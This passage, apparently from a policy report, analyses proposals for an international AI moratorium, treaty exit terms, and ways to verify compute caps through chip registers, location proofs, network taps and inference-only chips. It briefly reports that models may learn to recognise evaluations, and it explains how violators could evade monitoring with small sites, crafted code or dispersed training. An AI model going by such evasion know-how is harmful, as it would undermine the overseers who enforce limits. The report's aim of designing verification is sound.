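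All five restraints lasted more than a decade, but none is fully in force today. They left each side with other means of defence. A navy without new battleships still had its old ones, as well as cruisers and submarines, and the superpowers could hit the same targets with long-range missiles after destroying their intermediate-range ones. No great power has knowingly given up a weapon it considered both decisive and irreplaceable. The objection is therefore right about complete renunciation but too pessimistic about ceilings and pauses. A moratorium that let every country keep its existing AI models would be a ceiling, but it would be much harder to accept for a government that expected the next model to decide the contest.

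### The conditions, from the best supported to the least

1. States can manage without the forbidden thing, because it has little military value, because they keep a substitute, or because they may keep enough of it. This fits nearly every lasting agreement, and the Soviet biological programme shows what can happen when one party disagrees.
2. Others can detect a violation without learning much else. This explains both the naval treaties and the failure to limit armies and aircraft. It matters less when nobody wants the weapon.
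3. The rule is simple. Complete bans have generally survived war better than rules about permitted targets. The Cold War missile treaties were complicated, but they had only two parties and applied in peacetime.
4. Few countries have to agree. Two governments could negotiate the ABM and INF treaties, and CNAS links the collapse of both to the rise of other powers. But the chemical weapons treaty has 193 parties, so a large membership is not fatal.
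5. Joining brings rewards that outsiders cannot get. The Montreal Protocol is strong evidence for this in trade and the environment. Among weapons treaties the evidence is thinner, because export rules helped the chemical ban but did not stop governments that badly wanted a weapon.

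## What an AI moratorium would forbid, and when it would end

Proposals for an AI moratorium differ in what they would forbid. One group of campaigners would ban only superintelligence. A draft treaty would forbid any training run above a certain size, and two leading companies have proposed limiting how capable a model may become until its safeguards are strong enough. Most of the proposals include little detail about how the restrictions would end, which a government will want to know before it joins.

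### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit behind the 2023 pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) reports that tens of thousands of people signed it. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported building it. All other AI work would remain legal. The statement does not name anyone to decide whether a project counts as developing superintelligence or whether scientists agree. The bill from Greg Casar and Bernie Sanders would make such a ban permanent.

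A developer could easily appear to obey a rule like this by describing its next model as a better programming assistant. It might be sincere, because nobody can reliably predict what abilities a training run will produce. Chemical weapons inspectors can ask whether the type and quantity of a chemical fit its stated use. For AI, the nearest equivalents are the size of the training run and the abilities of the finished model, so enforcing a ban on superintelligence would also require a limit on one or the other. But a definition by purpose doesn't have to list every substance or method it covers. The chemical treaty covered Novichoks long before its members added them to the schedules, and a ban on superintelligence would cover a system built by a method nobody has thought of yet.

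### A cap on training compute

Scher and his colleagues wrote the most detailed proposal, a draft treaty that MIRI, the Californian AI safety institute, published in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition, run its executive council and press all other countries to join. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American halt alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a halt by the two countries alone might gain a couple of years. The treaty would sort new training runs by their compute:

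| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The coalition must approve and monitor the run |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |

Nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, together outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. If they do useful work 40 per cent of the time, they perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second between them. The time they need to reach each threshold is

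10²² ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days

10²⁴ ÷ (6.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 160 million seconds, or 5 years

The owner of the largest unmonitored cluster could therefore train a model without the required approval, but would need about five years to reach the cap. A site with 100,000 such chips would pass the cap within seven hours.

Scher and colleagues set the cap low because nobody knows how large a training run must be to produce dangerous abilities. They also expect better algorithms and data to make a model trained at the cap more capable by the time a treaty takes effect. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two models already in use, took four to five times as much compute to train as the cap allows. Companies could keep running these and other existing models, but they could not train new ones with that much compute.

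The same improvements would keep weakening the cap afterwards. Finke points out that a compute limit alone would not pause AI development, even if it were lower than what companies commonly use. A developer could also train a small model on a larger existing model's answers, which gives it some of the larger model's ability with little compute. The draft treaty therefore lets its members change the thresholds and forbids research that leads towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to verify. Other research would stay legal, but the boundary between legal and forbidden research is much harder to define than a limit on the number of operations.

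Scher and colleagues accept that the world would lose useful AI under their treaty, that the United States would give up its lead, and that inspections might leak secrets. They still prefer the treaty to a race they think could end in human extinction.

### Limits on what a model can do

The six-month pause proposed in a 2023 open letter would have forbidden training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. The letter did not specify how to measure a model's power, and OpenAI had not disclosed how large GPT-4 was. Other AI work could continue. The letter called for a pause that outsiders could verify and that included all the main developers, and it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. The laboratories carried on and no government stepped in. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company that July.

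In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei also proposed checkpoints based on capability thresholds, but without a halt. A developer whose model reached a threshold would have to demonstrate specific safety properties before advancing or deploying it. According to NDTV Profit, he also suggested limits on compute but thought them easier to evade than tests of behaviour. For agreements between countries, he proposed four stages. Governments would first ban dangerous uses, such as developing biological weapons, then require safety assessments before release, then limit AI self-improvement, and finally restrict the pace of development more broadly.

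On 30 November Amodei proposed legislation that would give such checkpoints legal force. Developers would have to assess risks when they start training a frontier model, when they begin using it internally, and before they release it. Government agencies or approved outsiders would test the models. The authorities could block the training or deployment of a model whose safeguards did not match its abilities, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

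Amodei also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the regulator could extend the wait. If each generation has to help build the next, a 60-day wait allows at most six generations a year and a 90-day wait at most four, however fast the models work. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait, which would allow at most 26. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* attributes the shorter wait to commercial pressure, though Amodei says the company may lengthen it.

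During the 14 days, Anthropic's staff may still use the model for safety and security research once the company has judged it safe for internal use. This exception depends on the purpose of the work, which would be hard to police in a less willing company because developers can also use a better test of a model's abilities to find what to improve. Similarly, the blogger thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that he does not know how a law could specify a risk assessment that a reluctant company would find hard to game.

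OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the same day. It calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety methods improve, but developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. For the first limit, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. Below the limit, companies would keep working and competing as before. The proposal does not specify a figure for the first limit or who would enforce it.

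### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI does suggest a measure. Its chief scientist set out the case on 22 November in a blog post, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts the next token, or fragment of text. Developers usually work with its logarithm:

log-perplexity = −(average of ln p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, and a lower score is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 typically gave the actual next token a probability of e^(−0.91), or about 40 per cent. OpenAI saw powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge below 0.8. Pachocki expects more to emerge between 0.7 and 0.68, where the typical probability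 reaches about 50 per cent, but he does not know what they will be. He wants developers to promise not to cross a common limit until they have better ways to monitor their models.

A perplexity limit would register gains from better algorithms, which a compute cap misses. But the scores of different companies are hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do, and this lowers their score per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700. If the first scores 0.91, the second scores

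0.91 × 1,300 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 0.70

One model would appear level with GPT-4 and the other about to exceed the limit. Measuring the score per character instead of per token would remove this particular distortion.

Perplexity also fails to measure much of what makes a model useful or dangerous. Pachocki himself says that reasoning step by step greatly increases a model's abilities without improving its perplexity score, according to Mint's *Explained*. OpenAI's models improved enormously in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, but their perplexity hardly changed, as thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. A limit set just below GPT-4's score in 2023 might not have stopped any of that progress. A developer close to the limit could stop pretraining and put its effort into the later stages of training.

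Direct capability tests would catch those gains, but a developer can test half-heartedly, and Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising when they are being evaluated. A model cannot hide how many chips its training used. Compute is therefore the best basis for stopping a large run before it starts. A regulator can test capabilities only after at least some training, so those tests are more useful for deciding whether a developer may continue.

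### How treaties let their members leave

In 2026 Finke compared the exit terms of eight treaties or groups of treaties. None includes a test for whether the treaty has achieved its purpose and can end. The terms mainly cover members that want to leave early.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice to leave |
|---|---|---|
| START I | 15 years, then five-year extensions | 6 months |
| New START | 10 years, with an extension of up to five | 3 months |
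| Washington Naval Treaty | At least until the end of 1936 | 2 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 25 years at first, now indefinite | 3 months |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | Unlimited | 12 months |
| ABM Treaty | Unlimited | 6 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Unlimited | 3 months |
| Paris Agreement on climate change | No end date, and no notice in the first three years | 1 year |
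| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer and Montreal Protocol | No end date, and no notice in the first four years | 1 year |

(Finke gives six months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but its Article X requires three.)

A country that joins a treaty without an exit clause may find it hard to leave lawfully. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, a member may leave in the way the treaty provides or with the consent of all the others. Without an exit clause or that consent, a member may leave only if the parties meant to allow this or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A fundamental change of circumstances can also release a member, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential reason for their consent to the treaty, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Finke suggests that a country outside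 an AI agreement might cause such a change by coming close to overtaking the members. But the negotiators would almost certainly have discussed outsiders, which would weaken the argument because they would then have foreseen the problem.

Any member of the Washington Naval Treaty could end it for everybody by giving two years' notice, without giving a reason. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty lapsed at the end of 1936. The delay gave Britain and the United States time to prepare, but Japan used it too. Its navy had begun designing the *Yamato*, a battleship far above the treaty's size limit, in 1934, and started building it in 1937. The treaty restricted construction but not design, much as the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 left countries free to prepare tests.

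The ABM Treaty had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left the following June. President George W. Bush said the treaty hindered American defences against missiles from terrorists and hostile states, and did not accuse Russia of a violation. Russia called the decision a mistake, but nobody had the authority to overrule it. A clause like this lets a government leave whenever it is willing to state a reason in public.

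### Finke's terms for an AI agreement

Finke considers an agreement in which NATO's members and China cap training compute, then raise the cap in steps as they meet agreed conditions. He judges possible conditions by four tests, in this order of importance:

1. Accuracy: does the condition show that the risks have really fallen, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it?
2. Sovereignty: does it leave members enough control that they would rather stay than cheat?
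3. Verifiability: can all members tell whether someone has met it?
4. Precedent: has something similar worked in an earlier treaty?

A fixed end date is easy to verify and has many precedents, but the danger may be as great on that day as before. Developers who expect the agreement to lapse can also spend the last months preparing to resume. The moratorium could instead end after a period without AI accidents. However, someone who wanted to keep the restrictions could stage an accident, and a quiet period under a cap is weak evidence about what would happen after the cap is lifted.

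Progress in safety research scores highest for accuracy, but nobody has agreed how much would be enough. Finke describes an experiment in which paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. No tester succeeded in all ten test cases, but when the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. An agreement that relied on the first result would have relaxed its limits too early. The MIRI draft would set broader conditions, including strong controls on misuse, a cautious AI project under worldwide monitoring, and a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work.

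Finke recommends a term of five years. At the start, the members would set up a new organisation to propose conditions for raising the cap. These conditions would have to address rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. If the members could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a member could leave on four months' notice.

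Finke bases the four-month notice period for withdrawal on a hypothetical outsider that acquires enough chips to train at the limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice as soon as building began would be free to respond by the time the outsider was ready. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

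Putting off the hardest question makes an early agreement easier, but a reluctant member could then reject every proposed condition for five years, refuse an extension and wait for the cap to lapse. Four months' notice is also short for the members that stay. A country that leaves may not need a new data centre, because the chips that run existing models can start training new ones as soon as the notice expires. Longer notice would give the others more time to respond, but a government that felt trapped might cheat instead of leaving.

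### Whether a pause stores up a jump

Critics fear that progress would return all at once when a pause ended. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a version of this argument in February 2023, writing that developing AI sooner would leave less unused computing power for a sudden advance. By November 2026 he supported Pachocki's common limits on AI development, according to Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric*.

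The size of the jump after a pause depends on what continues during it. Suppose developers normally quadruple the compute of their largest training runs every year. Over three years, they would increase it 64-fold in three steps and could study the models at each one. If they stopped training for those three years but kept adding chips at the same rate, they could make the 64-fold increase at once when the pause ended. If their stock of chips only doubled each year, the increase would be eightfold. Better algorithms discovered during the pause would add to either jump. The Soviet return to nuclear testing in 1961 shows how quickly a prepared country can resume.

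Raising the cap in steps, as Finke suggests, would spread the increase out. If the cap doubled every six months, a 64-fold rise would again take three years. But this works only while members obey the agreement, so if the pause ended in a dispute, the whole increase could happen at once.

Developers would also know more about safety after a pause. How much more depends on whether they learn mainly by studying existing models or by working with stronger ones. Amodei would use extra time to improve day-to-day security, alignment, testing and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Interpretability methods are still limited even for today's models, so researchers have plenty to do without new models. But some dangers may appear only in more capable models, and a pause would delay research on them.

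Anthropic's recent delay is a small example of how a developer can use extra time. The company moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, and Amodei says this helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. This work was useful by the company's own account, but it is far from a method for controlling superintelligence. Without a pause, safety research may fall further behind. Pachocki thinks AI could speed up pretraining research as soon as 2027, and he doubts that AI will help with monitoring and alignment enough to keep pace.

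The possibility of a jump is a good argument against a short pause that covers only training and ends on a fixed date. It is a weaker argument against a longer moratorium that also limits research and chip stocks and raises the cap gradually, but governments would find such a moratorium much harder to negotiate.

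## Verifying limits on AI chips and training runs

A cap on training compute is useful only if the members of an agreement can find the chips and learn what they are being used for. In *How to Catch a GPU* (a graphics processing unit, the most common kind of AI chip), Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) split this work into three tasks: sending every new chip to a monitored site, finding the chips that already exist, and checking that the monitored sites obey the rules. They compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that most of the detail concerned the monitored sites. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because a violation will need fewer chips as AI methods improve.

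### From the factory to the register

Many companies design AI chips. Nvidia and AMD sell theirs widely, while Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Alibaba and Huawei develop chips for their own services, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). Far fewer companies can manufacture them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and its mirrors come from one German firm, Zeiss, as Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* explains. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make the high-bandwidth memory that supplies the processor with data. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the step that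 joins processor and memory into one unit.

Packaging plants and memory makers are probably the best places to count AI chips. In 2025 the four largest AI chip designers used about 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced processor production, according to *Measured from the feed* (2026). An inspector who counted processors would have to separate AI chips from a much larger number of others. Inspectors could also check a packaging plant's declared output against the memory makers' records. Suppose each AI chip needs six stacks of memory and the plant received 6.3 million stacks. The plant should have produced about 1.05 million chips, so if it declared 1 million, it would have to account for the other 50,000 as faulty units or unused stock. Inspectors in Iraq used purchases of growth medium in much the same way.

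If counting failed, governments could stop production altogether by closing a handful of plants. *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues for doing this first because chip factories, unlike data centres, are hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips. They expect a secret factory to become possible only if much simpler chips are enough for a violation, and by then hidden data centres would be even harder to find than the factory.

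Chinese chip factories would need the same inspectors as TSMC, because monitoring only the Western supply chain would miss the one China is building. William Fithian, a Berkeley statistician, told Nautilus that Chinese firms can make the second-best type of lithography machine but still need foreign components. Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training its next Qwen models on its own chips, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026).

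American officials enforcing export controls monitor chip sales but don't track the chips afterwards, so smuggling can go unnoticed. On 1 October 2026 police arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. Prosecutors allege that servers worth more than $300 million went to China through Malaysia and Singapore with false paperwork. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on chip trafficking, cites an estimate that Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion reached forbidden destinations in three months of 2025. In the cases it describes, investigators worked out the route from shipping and payment records months or years later. A register that tracked each chip by serial number from factory to data centre could reveal a missing chip at the next inspection.

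Existing chips are harder to register. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China. The other 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use these figures, think researchers could trace much of this last group too, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Fithian expects tax records to help, because a business that buys $10 million of computers will want to deduct the cost.

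Knowing who owns AI chips does not always reveal where they are. Epoch AI has located only about 15 per cent of the chips, though it used public sources and looked just for large sites.

### Where a chip is

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe two ways to keep track of a registered chip. Inspectors could visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They could start immediately if the host let them in. Alternatively, the chip could prove its location from a distance. A server at a known place would send it a message, the chip would sign a reply with a secret key, and the server would measure the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on the distance:

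greatest possible distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a chip replies to a server's message within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 300,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,500 kilometres away, because signals can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres per second. Using servers in several places could narrow down the chip's location. The owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive early, so a chip in China could not pass for one in California. The weak point is the secret key the chip uses to identify itself, since anyone who extracted it could answer from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think chips would need better protection against tampering before governments could rely on this method.

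### Six layers of checks on what chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the owner uses them for. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) says a developer might have to prove the size of a training run, the safety tests it carried out and their results. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent sources of evidence, called layers. Each should eventually be enough to verify compliance on its own, so a violator would have to defeat all six.

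| Layer | How it works | State of readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip runs only approved software and keeps a log of its work | Basic versions are common, but not secure against a hostile government |
| Network taps | Devices on the cables compare the data passing between chips with the declared work | Unfinished; the strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
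| Power meters and other sensors | Sensors estimate how much the chips worked, and a separate computer repeats samples of the declared work | Unfinished |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Ready to introduce |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Ready to introduce |
| National intelligence | Governments use their own spies and intercepted communications | Already in use |

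Baker and colleagues found plausible solutions to every technical problem they identified, but they expect that a determined government could get round the first three layers until engineers have built real versions and tested them by attacking them. Scher and Thiergart also think most of the methods need years of research. They are more optimistic about one device, a secure processor beside the AI chip that could either save parts of the chip's memory for inspection or control which other chips it connects to. They estimated in November 2024 that engineers could design and test a version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Two years later, Fithian still describes verification tools as under development.

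The second and third layers depend on a kind of bookkeeping:

unexplained chip time = total chip time − chip time that inspectors have confirmed

A hypothetical data centre has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about the rate of an H100 that does useful work 40 per cent of the time. If inspectors confirm 95 per cent of its work over 180 days, the unconfirmed 5 per cent equals the output of 5,000 chips, or about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is too little for the largest training runs but about 31 times the limit of 10²⁴ operations in the MIRI draft treaty. To enforce that limit there, inspectors would have to confirm more than 99.8 per cent of the work.

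They would not have to repeat all of it. A developer could save its model at regular intervals during training, and inspectors could choose some of the steps at random and run them again. If 1 per cent of the steps were false, repeating 300 of them would find at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Repeating steps of a training run can verify it only if the repetition reveals false steps. Baker and colleagues warn that a dishonest developer might write code or choose data to pass the test, and researchers do not yet have a reliable way to detect this. An honest developer can also fail the test, because AI chips sometimes give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation.

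Governments that wanted to start now would have to rely mainly on people. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing inspectors in laboratories and data centres, where they could question employees, examine the equipment and have AI agents search the company's records for possible violations. These inspections would resemble the permanent ones at missile factories, but the inspectors would see far more than the outside of a container. They would work best against a large project with many staff, and a small group of loyal employees would be much harder to expose.

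### Hidden data centres and the height of the cap

The number of chips a violator needs depends on the cap. Suppose the violator wants to finish in 180 days, or about 1.56 × 10⁷ seconds, at the same rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 1.56 × 10⁷) ≈ 80,000 chips

If each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site would draw about 112 megawatts. The same calculation for other sizes gives these figures:

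| Training run | Chips needed for 180 days | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 160 | 0.22 MW |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,600 | 2.2 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 16,000 | 22 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 80,000 | 112 MW |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 160,000 | 224 MW |

The top row of the table is the MIRI cap. Of the other proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one would ban training above 10²⁵ FLOP and two would set the limit at 10²⁷. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, so current frontier runs fall near the bottom of the table or below it.

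Satellites can usually recognise a data centre that draws more than 10 megawatts, because it has unusually large cooling equipment for its size. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a test in which an image classifier found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. At 1 megawatt, a data centre can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket. About 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with no distinctive equipment outside.

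Electricity records have the same limitation. Researchers estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as the smallest of these.

In the example, a 10-megawatt site holds about 7,100 chips and can perform about 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations in 180 days. A cap much below that would be impossible to enforce by satellite, even against someone who made no effort to hide. Detection wouldn't be certain under a higher cap either, because a violator could run the same site for two years and reach about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, or divide the work among several smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also cannot rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They stress that the 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may do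 better.

For these reasons, Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into looking for secret buildings. The level of the cap matters here too, because the million or so chips missing from the accounts would be enough for about 12 simultaneous runs of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would need huge power supplies, or for more than 6,000 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would not. The six layers also don't cover the smaller runs, since Baker and colleagues designed them for projects that use thousands of chips for several months.

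A cap at 10²⁷ FLOP would be fairly easy to monitor, but it might allow the systems that advocates of a moratorium fear. A cap at 10²⁴ would give more protection if everyone obeyed it, but inspectors would need an almost complete register of the world's AI chips. The cap resembles the IAEA's significant quantity in that a lower threshold requires more inspection. However, the compute needed for a dangerous model falls as methods improve, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb depends on physics.

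### Telling training from inference

Most moratorium proposals would let companies keep running existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish that from training on the same chips. Power use alone is a poor guide when a government is trying to deceive inspectors, but the traffic between chips is more promising. During training, chips that work together must repeatedly exchange enormous amounts of data about the changes they calculate for the model's weights. Running a chatbot requires much less data to be sent, because it only has to receive questions and return text.

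*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes how inspectors could use this difference. High-speed cables carry about 400 gigabytes a second between server racks. Inspectors could replace them with ordinary connections at 100 megabytes a second, or install simple devices to confirm that traffic stays below 100 kilobytes a second. Consider a model with a trillion weights, each stored in two bytes. One full set of changes would be 2 terabytes, and sending it would take:

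- 5 seconds at 400 gigabytes a second
- about 5.6 hours at 100 megabytes a second
- about 231 days at 100 kilobytes a second

A connection of 100 kilobytes a second can still carry about 25,000 tokens of text a second, at roughly four bytes per token. Training requires many exchanges of data, so the slowest connection would make ordinary training across racks impractical. But researchers are developing training methods that need much less communication, and these would weaken the limit.

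Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones outside. Engineers could probably do this with small changes to existing equipment, and inspectors would not have to see anybody's code. At the rate used above, one group could perform about 8 × 10²³ operations in 180 days, which is just under the MIRI cap, and would exceed the cap in a year. Bandwidth limits are therefore much better at preventing frontier training than at enforcing a very low cap.

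*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists three measures, any one of which would make its author confident that checks on inference had slowed training substantially: accounting for more than 95 per cent of the computation, wiping the chips' memory every few minutes, or repeating enough of the output to reduce hidden communication to less than 0.01 per cent. The author knew of no prototype that had achieved any of them.

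A simpler stopgap would be to require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes this as one way to enforce a temporary American pause until better checks are ready. The requirement would leave little capacity for training, but somebody would still have to confirm that the customers were real.

### A ten-year pause built into the chips

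The inference-only chips that Holliday proposes would remove the need to distinguish training from inference on each machine. He, Fithian and more than two dozen other researchers in the United States, Britain and Canada set out the idea, which they called a "hardwired pause", in a working paper in early October 2026. While factories switched to the new chips, inspectors would register and monitor the old ones, and governments would retire them as replacements arrived.

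One chip design, which restricts the operations that training needs, could also block any model that had not passed safety tests. Another would build a particular model's weights into the circuits, where nobody could change them. Taalas has already made such a chip for a small version of Meta's Llama model, and AMD bought the company in August 2026, according to articles cited in *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026). These fixed chips are a poor investment while developers keep replacing their models, but Holliday, Fithian and the economist Barry Eichengreen argue in Mint that a pause would make them more attractive. The three would also allow internationally governed research sites to keep some training chips for declared, open work.

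The plan assumes that the United States and China both want to pause, as long as each can confirm that the other has. It also assumes that chip production remains concentrated and that a violator would need very many chips. By the plan's estimate, training a model significantly beyond Astra would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Fithian says all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) warns that growing stocks of compute would let a violator advance faster. The plan limits this risk better than a pause that lets companies keep buying ordinary chips, because new inference-only chips would add little to what a violator could train.

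The first difficulty is time. Scher and Thiergart estimated that inference-only chips would take one to four years to develop, and they doubted that existing inference chips were restricted enough. The world would have to rely on unfinished verification tools until the new chips replaced the old ones.

Inference-only chips are also less distinct from training chips than their name suggests. *Mutable Inference* (2026) presents a design that lets an inference chip learn while it answers questions, using capacity that would otherwise be idle. The design needed special circuits, which suggests that a chip without them would be bad at training, but inspectors would have to make sure that no factory added them. In *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs* (2026), researchers used a phone's AI chip and ordinary processor together to adapt models with up to about 4 billion weights, which is tiny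 by frontier standards. Making every kind of training impossible on an inference-only chip is probably unrealistic, so the chip has to make large training runs impractical instead.

A more fundamental objection is that inference now drives progress. In *Ban the H20*, Somala points out that reasoning models give better answers when they have more computing power, and that those answers can be used to train better models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) similarly doubts that large training runs are still the main bottleneck. Holliday replies that neither humans nor existing models could train the next model on inference-only chips. This would block one route to self-improvement, but existing models could still discover better training methods for use after the pause or on hidden chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) therefore lists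 limiting inference among the powers authorities may need.

If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a training run that needs 80,000 chips today would need 2,500 after five years and about 80 after ten. The real rate is uncertain, and progress might slow if researchers had fewer chips for experiments. This possibility is why the authors say only that a pause could last a decade "or more, depending on factors such as the pace" of efficiency gains. They also acknowledge that the pause might fail without a sufficiently complete count of existing chips, that the companies that own today's best models could become protected monopolists, and that governments might lose patience.

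### What compliance data would reveal

Governments might refuse even a reliable verification system if it revealed too much. Daley, writing in War on the Rocks, argues that apparently harmless compliance data can reveal secrets when a rival combines them with other information. Regular reports on chip use could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of breakdowns could show how dependable a country's computing network is. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and electricity use, such data might reveal when a new model was due. A rival could also store the data and analyse them again years later with better AI. Better analysis would therefore help to catch cheats but also make honest countries more reluctant to share information.

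One technical reply is to analyse the data without letting it leave the building. Both governments would examine the monitoring equipment before installing it, and it would report only whether the site had obeyed the rules. Some Nvidia chips can already run code approved by both sides while keeping each side's data hidden from the other. Scher and Thiergart warn that these chips may not be secure against a well-resourced government. Each side would also have to trust the computer that repeats samples of the work.

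Another approach is to measure things that reveal fewer secrets. Checking a limit on cable speed reveals little about the software, and the time a chip takes to reply can show roughly where it is without revealing the exact building. Combining results into less frequent reports also reveals less. One national statement a month gives a rival 12 data points a year, while daily figures from 100 data centres would give it 36,500. But with less reporting, the other side may learn of a violation later.

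Daley wants the inspected country to be able to check what the verification system collected, kept and passed on, instead of trusting inspectors to ignore what they see. He calls this "filterability", and says it is still conjecture whether any system could achieve it against a hostile state. Baker and colleagues would restrict monitoring to large projects, and require several parties to approve any action if the monitoring devices could also shut chips down. These rules would limit abuse, but engineers have not yet tested the devices against a government trying to steal secrets through them.

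If such equipment worked, it would remove much of the obstacle that Coe and Vaynman identified. AI Frontiers argues that governments need not wait for it, since human inspectors could already verify a slowdown. But inspectors who can read a company's records and question its staff would learn far more than a sealed device would report, so the countries that joined first would have to reveal the most.

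## Verifying limits on AI research

Because training methods and data keep improving, developers can train a more capable model each year under the same compute cap. The MIRI draft treaty would therefore restrict some research as well as training, although research is much harder to inspect than a data centre.

### How fast a fixed cap weakens

Researchers measure this progress by how much the compute needed for a given level of ability falls each year. If it falls by a factor of g, then after t years a run at the cap is worth

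effective compute = cap × gᵗ

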